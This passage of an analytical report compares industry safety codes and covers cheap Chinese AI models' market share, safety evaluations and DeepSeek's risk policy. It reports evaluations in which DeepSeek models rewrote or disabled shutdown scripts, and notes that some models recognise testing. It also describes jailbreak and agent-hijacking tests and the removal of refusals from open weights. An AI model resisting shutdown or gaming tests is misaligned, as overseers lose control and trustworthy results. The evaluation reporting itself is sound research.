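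When INPO began, government regulation limited competition between utilities, and Rees considered this one of INPO's advantages. Many plants later had to sell electricity at market prices, but INPO kept its members, and Hausman found that safety at those plants did not deteriorate. However, these were existing reactors whose new owners also joined INPO, which had yet to face new companies that might stay out.

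In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined the supplier programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) official said that newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, partly because it did not know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

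Most of these companies had never built a reactor. Several said they might join INPO, and insurers may eventually require them to. But the NRC was planning to reduce inspections at power plants, citing the industry's strong safety culture. Newcomers that stay outside INPO could benefit from lighter oversight its members had earned.

### What separates the two codes

The two industries differed in at least four ways that affect whether companies keep their promises.

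| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can punish a careless member | The association could expel it, but never had | The NRC can close its plant, and insurers can charge it more |
| Members are few enough to watch each other | 130 to 160 firms in the study | 22 members |
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes after Bhopal, but much less once the programme began | Yes, and owners share some of the cost |
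| Companies cannot operate outside the club | No, most chemical firms were outside | In practice yes, for existing commercial reactors |

Companies that are blamed for one another's failures may create a safety code, but shared blame did not make chemical companies reduce pollution faster. Punishment probably matters more, and its effect depends on whether a company can do business outside the association. An expelled chemical company would have joined more than 1,300 others that were already trading without the code. American antitrust law also prevents members from boycotting a company that refuses to join. A voluntary association therefore usually needs a government, an insurer or a large customer to make exclusion costly.

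Two cases cannot show which of the four conditions is essential, because INPO met them all and had little competition at first. People who wanted to copy INPO did not expect such a body to work alone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a co-chairman of the commission thought any such body should be in addition to strong federal regulation.

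The leading AI developers meet the condition of small numbers and may meet that of shared blame, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies, such as the leading developers' Frontier Model Forum, can help to reduce AI risks. But the Forum isn't backed by a regulator with licensing power, because no American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. One leading developer's blueprint, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would improve inspection by strengthening the federal centre that evaluates advanced models, but punishment would also require the power to stop a release. The condition on outsiders is the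 hardest to meet, because a Chinese company can publish a model's weights without joining an American association, and people can run the model without a licence or insurance. Compulsory membership would raise a concern that Lenox reports among antitrust experts, that leading firms use self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals. Developers also may not recover the cost of blocking a dangerous request, whereas preventing a reactor shutdown pays for itself.

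## Usage, spending and price data on cheaper AI models

The pressure on the leading developers' voluntary promises depends on how much business they are losing to cheaper models. On platforms where programmers can choose among many models, the leaders have lost most of their share of tokens. Their share of spending has fallen much less, and business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic was still rising in October 2026.

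### Tokens on developer platforms

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of AI models. In early 2025 Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that American companies sent through it. From 8 February 2026 their share stayed above 30% every week and peaked at 46%, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNBC report. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports a further rise to 63% in the first week of July, and about 58% soon afterwards.

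The November figures cover customers worldwide, not just American companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and together processed 111 trillion tokens. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, so the Chinese share of all tokens was at least 53% and possibly much higher.

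Developers can lose share without losing business. The three American models in the top nine were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three ranked below a Tencent model with 10.2 trillion tokens, so the OpenAI and Anthropic models must have processed at least 9 trillion together. A year earlier, in November 2025, the whole platform handled only 7.18 trillion tokens a week.

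Vercel, a web application host, runs a similar gateway. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). But in June, when the share was 29%, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives that one-in-eight figure and warns against treating one gateway as representative of the market.

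Token counts also give automated work a lot of weight. Agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *2026* (2026), an annual survey of corporate AI by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. One company's overnight coding job can therefore count for more than thousands of people typing questions.

### What businesses pay for

Ramp, a US expense-management company, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In July 2026, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Only 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI, up from 4.5% in January, paid for model-serving platforms, which give access to open-weight and Chinese models.

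The 6.1% is a share of AI buyers, while the other two figures are shares of all businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 3.6% of all businesses used the platforms in August, compared with 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI.

Ramp's measure could overstate or understate the use of open models. The platforms also sell access to closed models, so some of their customers may not use open ones at all. But the measure misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, because they pay no platform. And because any payment counts, a company that moved nine-tenths of its work to DeepSeek and kept a few Claude subscriptions would still appear as an Anthropic customer.

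So far the platforms' customers seem to be buying cheap models in addition to expensive ones. In June 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI buyer. Nobody can tell how much more these heavy users would have paid Anthropic if DeepSeek had not existed.

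Losing these customers would also hurt the leading developers most. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A shift among 6% of AI buyers could therefore have a large effect on that revenue if it includes most of the top 1%.

In Menlo Ventures' survey, open models accounted for 19% of companies' use in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending. Anthropic's share of what companies spend on API access (using a model through their own software) rose from 40% to 55%, and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95%, so on these figures Google lost share to Anthropic and OpenAI, not to cheap entrants. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures call for some caution, though Anthropic also ranks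 first in Ramp's payment data.

| Measure | Date | Share of Chinese or open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 58–63% (Chinese) |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | November 2026 | At least 53% (Chinese) |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% (open-weight) |
| Companies' use of AI, Menlo | 2026 | 19% (open) |
| Companies' spending on AI, Menlo | 2026 | 4% (open) |
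| US businesses paying a model-serving platform, Ramp | August 2026 | 3.6% |

Price accounts for a large part of the difference. Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but took roughly half of the spending, according to the investor Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*. An Anthropic token therefore brought in about seven times as much as the average token from everyone else. Suppose that cheap models have a share *t* of the tokens and that expensive ones cost *k* times as much per token. The cheap models' share of spending is then

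t / (t + k(1 − t)).

With *t* at 60% and *k* at 7, the share comes to 18%. The remaining gap between that and Menlo's 4% probably reflects who is in each sample. Developers who sign up to OpenRouter, a marketplace for comparing models, are the most likely to switch, and Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data leave out the developers' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps.

The expensive work has mostly stayed with the leading developers, even on OpenRouter. Writing and changing software is the largest category of spending there, and Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of it in November. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*), which is still a good result for an entrant.

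### Falling prices

Cheaper competitors can put pressure on the leaders' prices without taking many of their customers. Ramp observed in its letter on the June data that the leaders had not made the broad price cuts one would expect if they were losing business. Two months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced cuts, and the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens had fallen 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68. Part of the fall came from companies choosing cheaper models from the same suppliers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Some companies had made these models the default for all staff.

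Anthropic's safety filters and monitoring still cover an employee who switches from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, but not one who switches to a downloaded copy of Kimi. So far, American businesses appear to switch more often to a cheaper model from the same supplier, but a switch from Opus to Sonnet also reduces what Anthropic earns on each token.

Kharazian reports that the average price fell another 21% in the month to early November, while October spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If these figures cover roughly the same customers, those customers bought over a quarter more tokens for almost the same money. The leading developers also face a new American rival, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. In October, 6.3% of businesses were SpaceXAI customers, up from 4.1% a month earlier, and Kharazian expects the company to push prices down further. Falling prices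 are therefore weak evidence of competition from Chinese developers.

### How far named companies have switched

Public announcements range from one type of task to a company's entire traffic.

| Company | What it moved | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lindy, which makes AI assistants | All its traffic, in June 2026 | From Claude to DeepSeek |
| Thomson Reuters | Document review that had run on Claude | An in-house model based on Alibaba's Qwen |
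| Harvey | Its own new legal model, Tenet | Built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| AT&T | About 40% of its AI work, with a target of 70% within a year | Open models |
| Tinder | Some requests from ordinary users | Open-weight models |

Lindy, a start-up whose main cost is AI, is the only company here that switched completely. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports Lindy's claim that the switch cut its cost of running models by 90%. Tinder is probably more typical of larger companies. According to 机器之心, it expected in January to spend about $1 million a year on AI, but by July that figure had risen to $10 million. A company whose AI spending is growing this fast can move a lot of work to open models and still pay the leading developers more than it did the year before.

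Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports Harvey's claim that Tenet beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work done by agents. Harvey chose the comparison, and a model tuned for law should do well on legal work. But if the result holds up, a specialist can adapt a cheap general model to some of the most demanding work in its field. That would not fit disruption theory, which expects entrants to begin with the easy jobs and incumbents to be safest in the hardest ones.

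These cases make switching look more common than it is, because companies rarely announce that they have stayed with Claude. In August, PwC's global chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients talked about open models constantly but that he did not see them used at scale. One obstacle is setting up an open model, which requires a company to choose one, decide where to run it, evaluate it and check the download for malware.

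Buyers also have motives other than price. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on open-weight models partly to keep customer data from reaching an outside developer. A company that does this protects its own data but gives up the outside developer's filters, which protect everyone else. This is unlikely to do much harm in an office chat system, but the example shows why a buyer can sincerely regard an open model as the safer choice.

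### Fable 5 and the evidence for overshoot

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Ramp called it the best AI model ever to reach the market. In its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars. Fable tokens therefore cost about twice as much as Anthropic's others:

(11.4 / 6) / (88.6 / 94) = 2.0.

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models, so its tokens cost slightly less than the company's average. Ramp concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses will pay for better performance.

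That is evidence of price sensitivity, but only weak evidence of overshoot. A buyer who won't pay double for Fable may still want a better model than the one they have. One month is also a short time for companies to test a new product, particularly one whose release the US government had briefly blocked. Most importantly, the other 94% of those tokens still went to Anthropic, many of them to Opus, which Ramp also counts as a frontier model. The leaders' top models (Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. If most buyers already had more capability than they could use, that share should have fallen.

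Individual buyers' statements are better evidence. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said models such as Astra and Fable were already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Once open models reach the same level, Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for those tasks. AT&T's review of its own work had similar results.

For harder tasks, a model with a low price per token can cost more overall. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) estimated the cost of completing a typical business task to a fixed standard, including the staff time lost when a model fails. The total was about $2.56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 for the model that was cheapest per token. The result depends heavily on how much a failure costs, and would be quite different for sorting call transcripts, where mistakes cost little and software can catch many of them.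 Overshoot therefore seems to vary more between tasks within a company than between companies, which would explain why nearly all of the platforms' customers still pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why the entrants charge less

Minevich gives list prices of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a ratio of about 36. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro costs roughly a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 and has comparable benchmark scores. The two DeepSeek models differ about threefold in price, so part of the gap between Flash and GPT-5.5 must come from the size and type of model.

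DeepSeek does not appear to be selling access to its models for less than it costs to run them. Nolan cites a report in The Information that its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, meaning that about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue went on direct costs. The company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026, with investors paying for much of the development. It was trying to raise another 50 billion yuan.

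Efficiency probably explains much of the lower prices. American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, and Minevich argues that the shortage forced them to design models that need less computing power. He also credits state support. Some price cuts, such as Xiaomi's reduction of up to 99% in May, look more like attempts to win customers.

Free weights lower prices in a different way. Any hosting company can run a downloaded model without having paid to train it, so competition among hosts pushes prices close to the cost of running it. The developer has to make money in other ways. Nvidia, for example, hopes that open models will sell more chips, while Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3.

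Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can reduce development costs. eWeek reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of large-scale distillation, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its allegation needs independent support. Distillation does not directly make a model cheaper to run, because a distilled model needs as much computing power as any other model of the same size and design. But it may help a small model do the work of a larger one, which would save money on every request.

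Distillation also matters for safety, regardless of its effect on price. A company that trains its model on a leader's outputs can copy the leading model's skills without the filters and account checks, which stay on the leader's servers. It can also delete refusals from the training data.

### How much of the gap safeguards could explain

Omitted safeguards are unlikely to explain much of the difference in price. If safety accounted for a fifth of GPT-5.5's price, which is probably a generous estimate, the model without it would still cost $4.00 per million input tokens, about 29 times as much as V4 Flash. Safeguards would have to make up 97% of GPT-5.5's price to explain the whole difference from V4 Flash, and about 92% to explain the difference from V4-Pro.

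DeepSeek's low price does not force it to leave out safeguards. If it spent as much on filters and monitoring as it now spends on running its models, its API business would still have a gross margin of about 66%. This applies only to the service DeepSeek runs itself, not to downloaded copies of its models.

Anthropic, at least, has no urgent need to save money on safeguards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic was profitable and had $131 billion on hand, though it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power.

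The cost of filtering matters more for the leaders' cheaper models. A filter that cost 5 cents per million tokens to run would equal 1% of GPT-5.5's input price, too little to affect anyone's choice of supplier. The same filter would equal 7% of the $0.68 that Ramp's customers were paying on average, and 36% of the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. If OpenAI or Anthropic sold a small model at DeepSeek's price, the filter would be one of the model's larger costs, and the company would be much more tempted to run a weaker one than it is for Fable or Astra.

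## Safety tests and published policies of the cheaper AI developers

When users move to cheaper models, average safety falls only if those models have weaker protections. American, British and Chinese evaluators have found that they usually do, although the gap depends on the kind of danger and on whether the developer or the user runs the model. Some newer models did better than their predecessors. Written policies have been slower to appear, and DeepSeek published its first only in December 2026.

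### DeepSeek in 2025

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, it combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

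In the formula for average protection, *p* was therefore 92% for this kind of request and *q* was 6%. Each tenth of such requests that moved from the American models to R1-0528 would have lowered average protection by

0.1 × (92 − 6) = 8.6 percentage points.

CAISI also tested resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Customers who deploy such agents suffer much of the damage, so they have their own reason to want this weakness fixed.

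### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the evaluators added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system. Those tasks were not openly malicious, and a security team could have good reasons to set them. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond more to a stated bad purpose than to the danger of the work itself.

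On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. It did better against hijacking, as none of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

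A month later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a stronger model. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

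Kimi K3 was weaker at developing exploits. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block any of its attempts at offensive work.

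UK AISI and CAISI published these findings on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3 became available as a service and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release under a custom licence. The evaluators had found that the model was well behind the frontier, which may have reassured Moonshot. But they had also found that its safeguards did not work against one type of misuse, and that the model was more capable in that area than any earlier open-weight model.

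### Whether entrants improve

The contrast between R1-0528's 94% compliance and GLM-5.2's frequent refusals is weak evidence of rapid progress, because the models come from different companies and were tested differently. Successive versions of DeepSeek's models give a better comparison. DeepSeek commissioned the Beijing group Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, and agreed the payment in advance. DeepSeek had no say over the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

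Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than its predecessor. The new version was less able to manipulate people covertly. It was also more likely to refuse to argue for harmful things, though still clearly less likely than competing models. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails, which are filters that run outside the model, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

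The guardrails also made the model less likely to interfere when someone tried to turn it off. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests without them and in 12% with them, so the safety of a DeepSeek model in use depends heavily on who hosts it.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations of the later V4.1 Flash. In Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun describes the model as safer than earlier V4 models in several areas, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate dropped to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A business that knows about this problem can therefore avoid most of it by including that instruction.

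These results partly fit the prediction that an entrant moving upmarket will first improve the protections its customers want. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, which matters to any business that runs agents, but its safeguards were weak on biology and exploit development, where outsiders would suffer most of the harm. The prediction does not explain why GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with steady improvement, because it was a more capable hacker than GLM-5.2 but its safeguards were no better at preventing exploit work.

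### What the tests cannot show

CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but reached the American models through their developers' services. So in the safeguard tests, the American models had their outer filters and GLM-5.2 did not. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it probably makes Z.ai's own service look worse than it is, since Z.ai may run filters that CAISI did not test. Concordia's results for DeepSeek suggest that such filters can make a large difference.

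The same tests may understate the risk of a determined attacker misusing an open-weight model. CAISI tested the models with their built-in safeguards intact, and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. Someone with the skill to alter GLM-5.2 in this way would have no reason to use jailbreaks. CAISI's results measure only how easy a model is to misuse through prompts, so they set a lower limit on the risk.

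The test sets are also small. A model that refuses 26% of exploit tasks in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of ten (0.74 to the tenth power). Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The broad findings hold despite this uncertainty, but the tests are too small to rank two models with similar scores.

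CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the details are correct. A confident wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as a correct one, even though it may be useless to an attacker. Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested. Concordia saw this often in its shutdown tests and advises caution in interpreting those results.

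Bias is unlikely to explain CAISI's main result, though it could have affected the size of the gap or which models CAISI chose to test. CAISI is a US government body judging foreign competitors of American companies. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and CAISI might choose tests to suit that view. But it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses, and Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests. Concordia, which DeepSeek was paying, also found weak protection against jailbreaks.

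Testing has been uneven across models. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 covered ability and censorship but not safeguards. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results were not published for months. The British institute had existed since 2023, but Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed individually. As a result, most of the models that customers are switching to have never been tested in a way that would allow a comparison with Claude or GPT.

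### Testing and disclosure in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, runs the most regular official testing in China. It began its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

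CAICT mostly does not name the models in its detailed results. It reports, for instance, that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often under attack, but does not identify it. Anonymous results can help a ministry follow the industry and may encourage companies to take part. But they do little to help a buyer compare two models, and a company with a poor score loses no customers. ADAC named the Landwind when it published the car's crash test, which made things much harder for the importer.

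Chinese evaluators also use "safety" in a wider sense. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they treated as a new kind of content risk. In China such categories include politics, so a good Chinese rating may partly reflect censorship that a foreign customer would consider a defect. In July 2026 the authorities started building another benchmark, whose targets include data leaks and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Both problems mainly affect the model's users.

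The developers themselves publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and for nine of those, the result was available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

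The 3.6% figure somewhat understates disclosure for important models because it counts minor variants and flagships equally. The companies may also have run tests that they kept private. But Z.ai published no results on safeguards or hijacking for GLM-5.2, its strong flagship model, so the gap is not confined to minor releases. Buyers cannot reward a company for tests they never see, which is the condition for Akerlof's lemons problem.

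### Who has promised what

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, made similar commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They promised to test their models for serious risks and to be more open about them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compared these promises with Western ones, saw Chinese concern about AI risk growing along with Chinese capabilities.

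Few of the Chinese signatories then produced a detailed policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published framework, none of them Chinese, although every Seoul signatory had promised one. Z.ai could argue that its models were not advanced enough for the commitments to apply, but that argument weakens as its models approach the frontier.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index in late 2025.

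| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published framework found | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D |
| Alibaba | No | No | D− |

The grades come from a panel's judgement and depend largely on what companies disclose, so they are a rough guide to practice. They also predate most of the models described here and DeepSeek's new policy.

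The panel gave Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about the same grades as Z.ai and DeepSeek, even though both American companies could afford extensive safety work. Low grades are therefore not simply a result of low prices or a shortage of money. Both companies had published frameworks by then, and xAI's even defined a catastrophe by numbers of deaths and amounts of economic damage, but the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI's did not set out a formal process for identifying risks. Both entered the frontier race late, and being behind may matter more than being cheap, which would fit the experiment in which lagging participants took more risks. With only two such companies, though, their low grades could equally come from their leaders' views about safety.

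### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for releasing its weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the guardrails that a downloaded copy would lack (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Concordia had just found that V4 Pro was weakest without those guardrails.

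The policy assigns a model a tier in each risk area. Let *c* be the model's capability in one area, *o* that of the strongest available open-weight model, and *f* that of the leading closed models.

| Tier | Condition | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | *c* < *o* | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | *o* ≤ *c* < *f* | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
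| L3 | *c* ≥ *f* | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's "red lines", and the committee's approval |

Because *o* and *f* depend on other companies, DeepSeek's requirements for a model can loosen without any change to the policy or to how dangerous the model is. A new DeepSeek model that matched the best closed models at hacking would fall in L3. If OpenAI then released a better one, *f* would rise and DeepSeek's model would drop to L2. If Moonshot also released the weights of a model better at hacking than DeepSeek's, *o* would rise too, and DeepSeek could release its own model under the standard procedure.

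A reasonable argument for this design is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download a stronger one. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful company would set the standard for all the others. The policy also includes little about how well a model's safeguards work. Concordia had found V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably have been rated L1 throughout, despite its weak resistance to jailbreaks.

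DeepSeek's risk management policy depends heavily on an ethics committee. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee must have at least seven members from teams including management, security and product, and DeepSeek will invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. It did promise to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. Outsiders will be able to check that this statement exists, but not whether the safety margin it describes is real.

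The policy is still a large step for a company that had no public framework a year earlier. It shows that an entrant with a growing market share may raise its written standard. However, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first test will come when DeepSeek has a model in L3 and a competitor is about to release the weights of a similar one.

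### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights see them as a safety measure in their own right. Outside researchers can examine a model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published no safeguard results, but within about a month of the model's release outsiders had tested it and reported its weaknesses. Security teams can also adapt an open model and run it on their own systems, which is useful to a hospital or bank that may not want to send details of its weak points to a foreign company's servers. The Straits Times (2026) notes in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese developers have promoted this use.

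Supporters of open weights also worry about who controls the technology. If the most capable models exist only on the servers of three or four companies, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes. They can withdraw a model that a business depends on, or refuse a whole country. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024, when Meta was the best-known developer of open models, that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Anthropic restricts its Mythos line to vetted partners, which is a sensible precaution against misuse but also the kind of private control that supporters of open weights object to.

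The main reply is that a developer cannot recall released weights. Z.ai can correct a weakness in its next model, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore helps future customers, but attackers may also use it to learn which existing model is worth keeping.

Defenders benefit from an open model only if they can repair their systems before attackers use the same abilities against them. The British institute warned in July that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before open models caught up with the leading hacking abilities of the day (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 puts that window at about four months, for a model that was not the strongest of its time. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a small hospital or water utility often cannot, and it may not have anyone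 to run a defensive model.

Some biological risks have no comparable defence. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and people have to agree to take it. The case for open weights is therefore stronger for hacking than for help with pathogens, and stronger still for the routine work that makes up most of the demand. DeepSeek's policy allows for this in principle by judging each area of risk separately. But a company cannot release the weights for one purpose and withhold them for another, so an unacceptable risk in any one area should be enough to keep a model closed.

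The Chinese government has not settled whether to restrict open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as part of a long-standing official habit of insisting on both development and security. Analysts in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, think the government may tighten its approach as Chinese models near the frontier. If it does, some of the strongest entrants could become more like the incumbents, keeping their best models on servers they control and releasing only the weaker ones for free download.

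## What the leading AI companies changed in their own commitments

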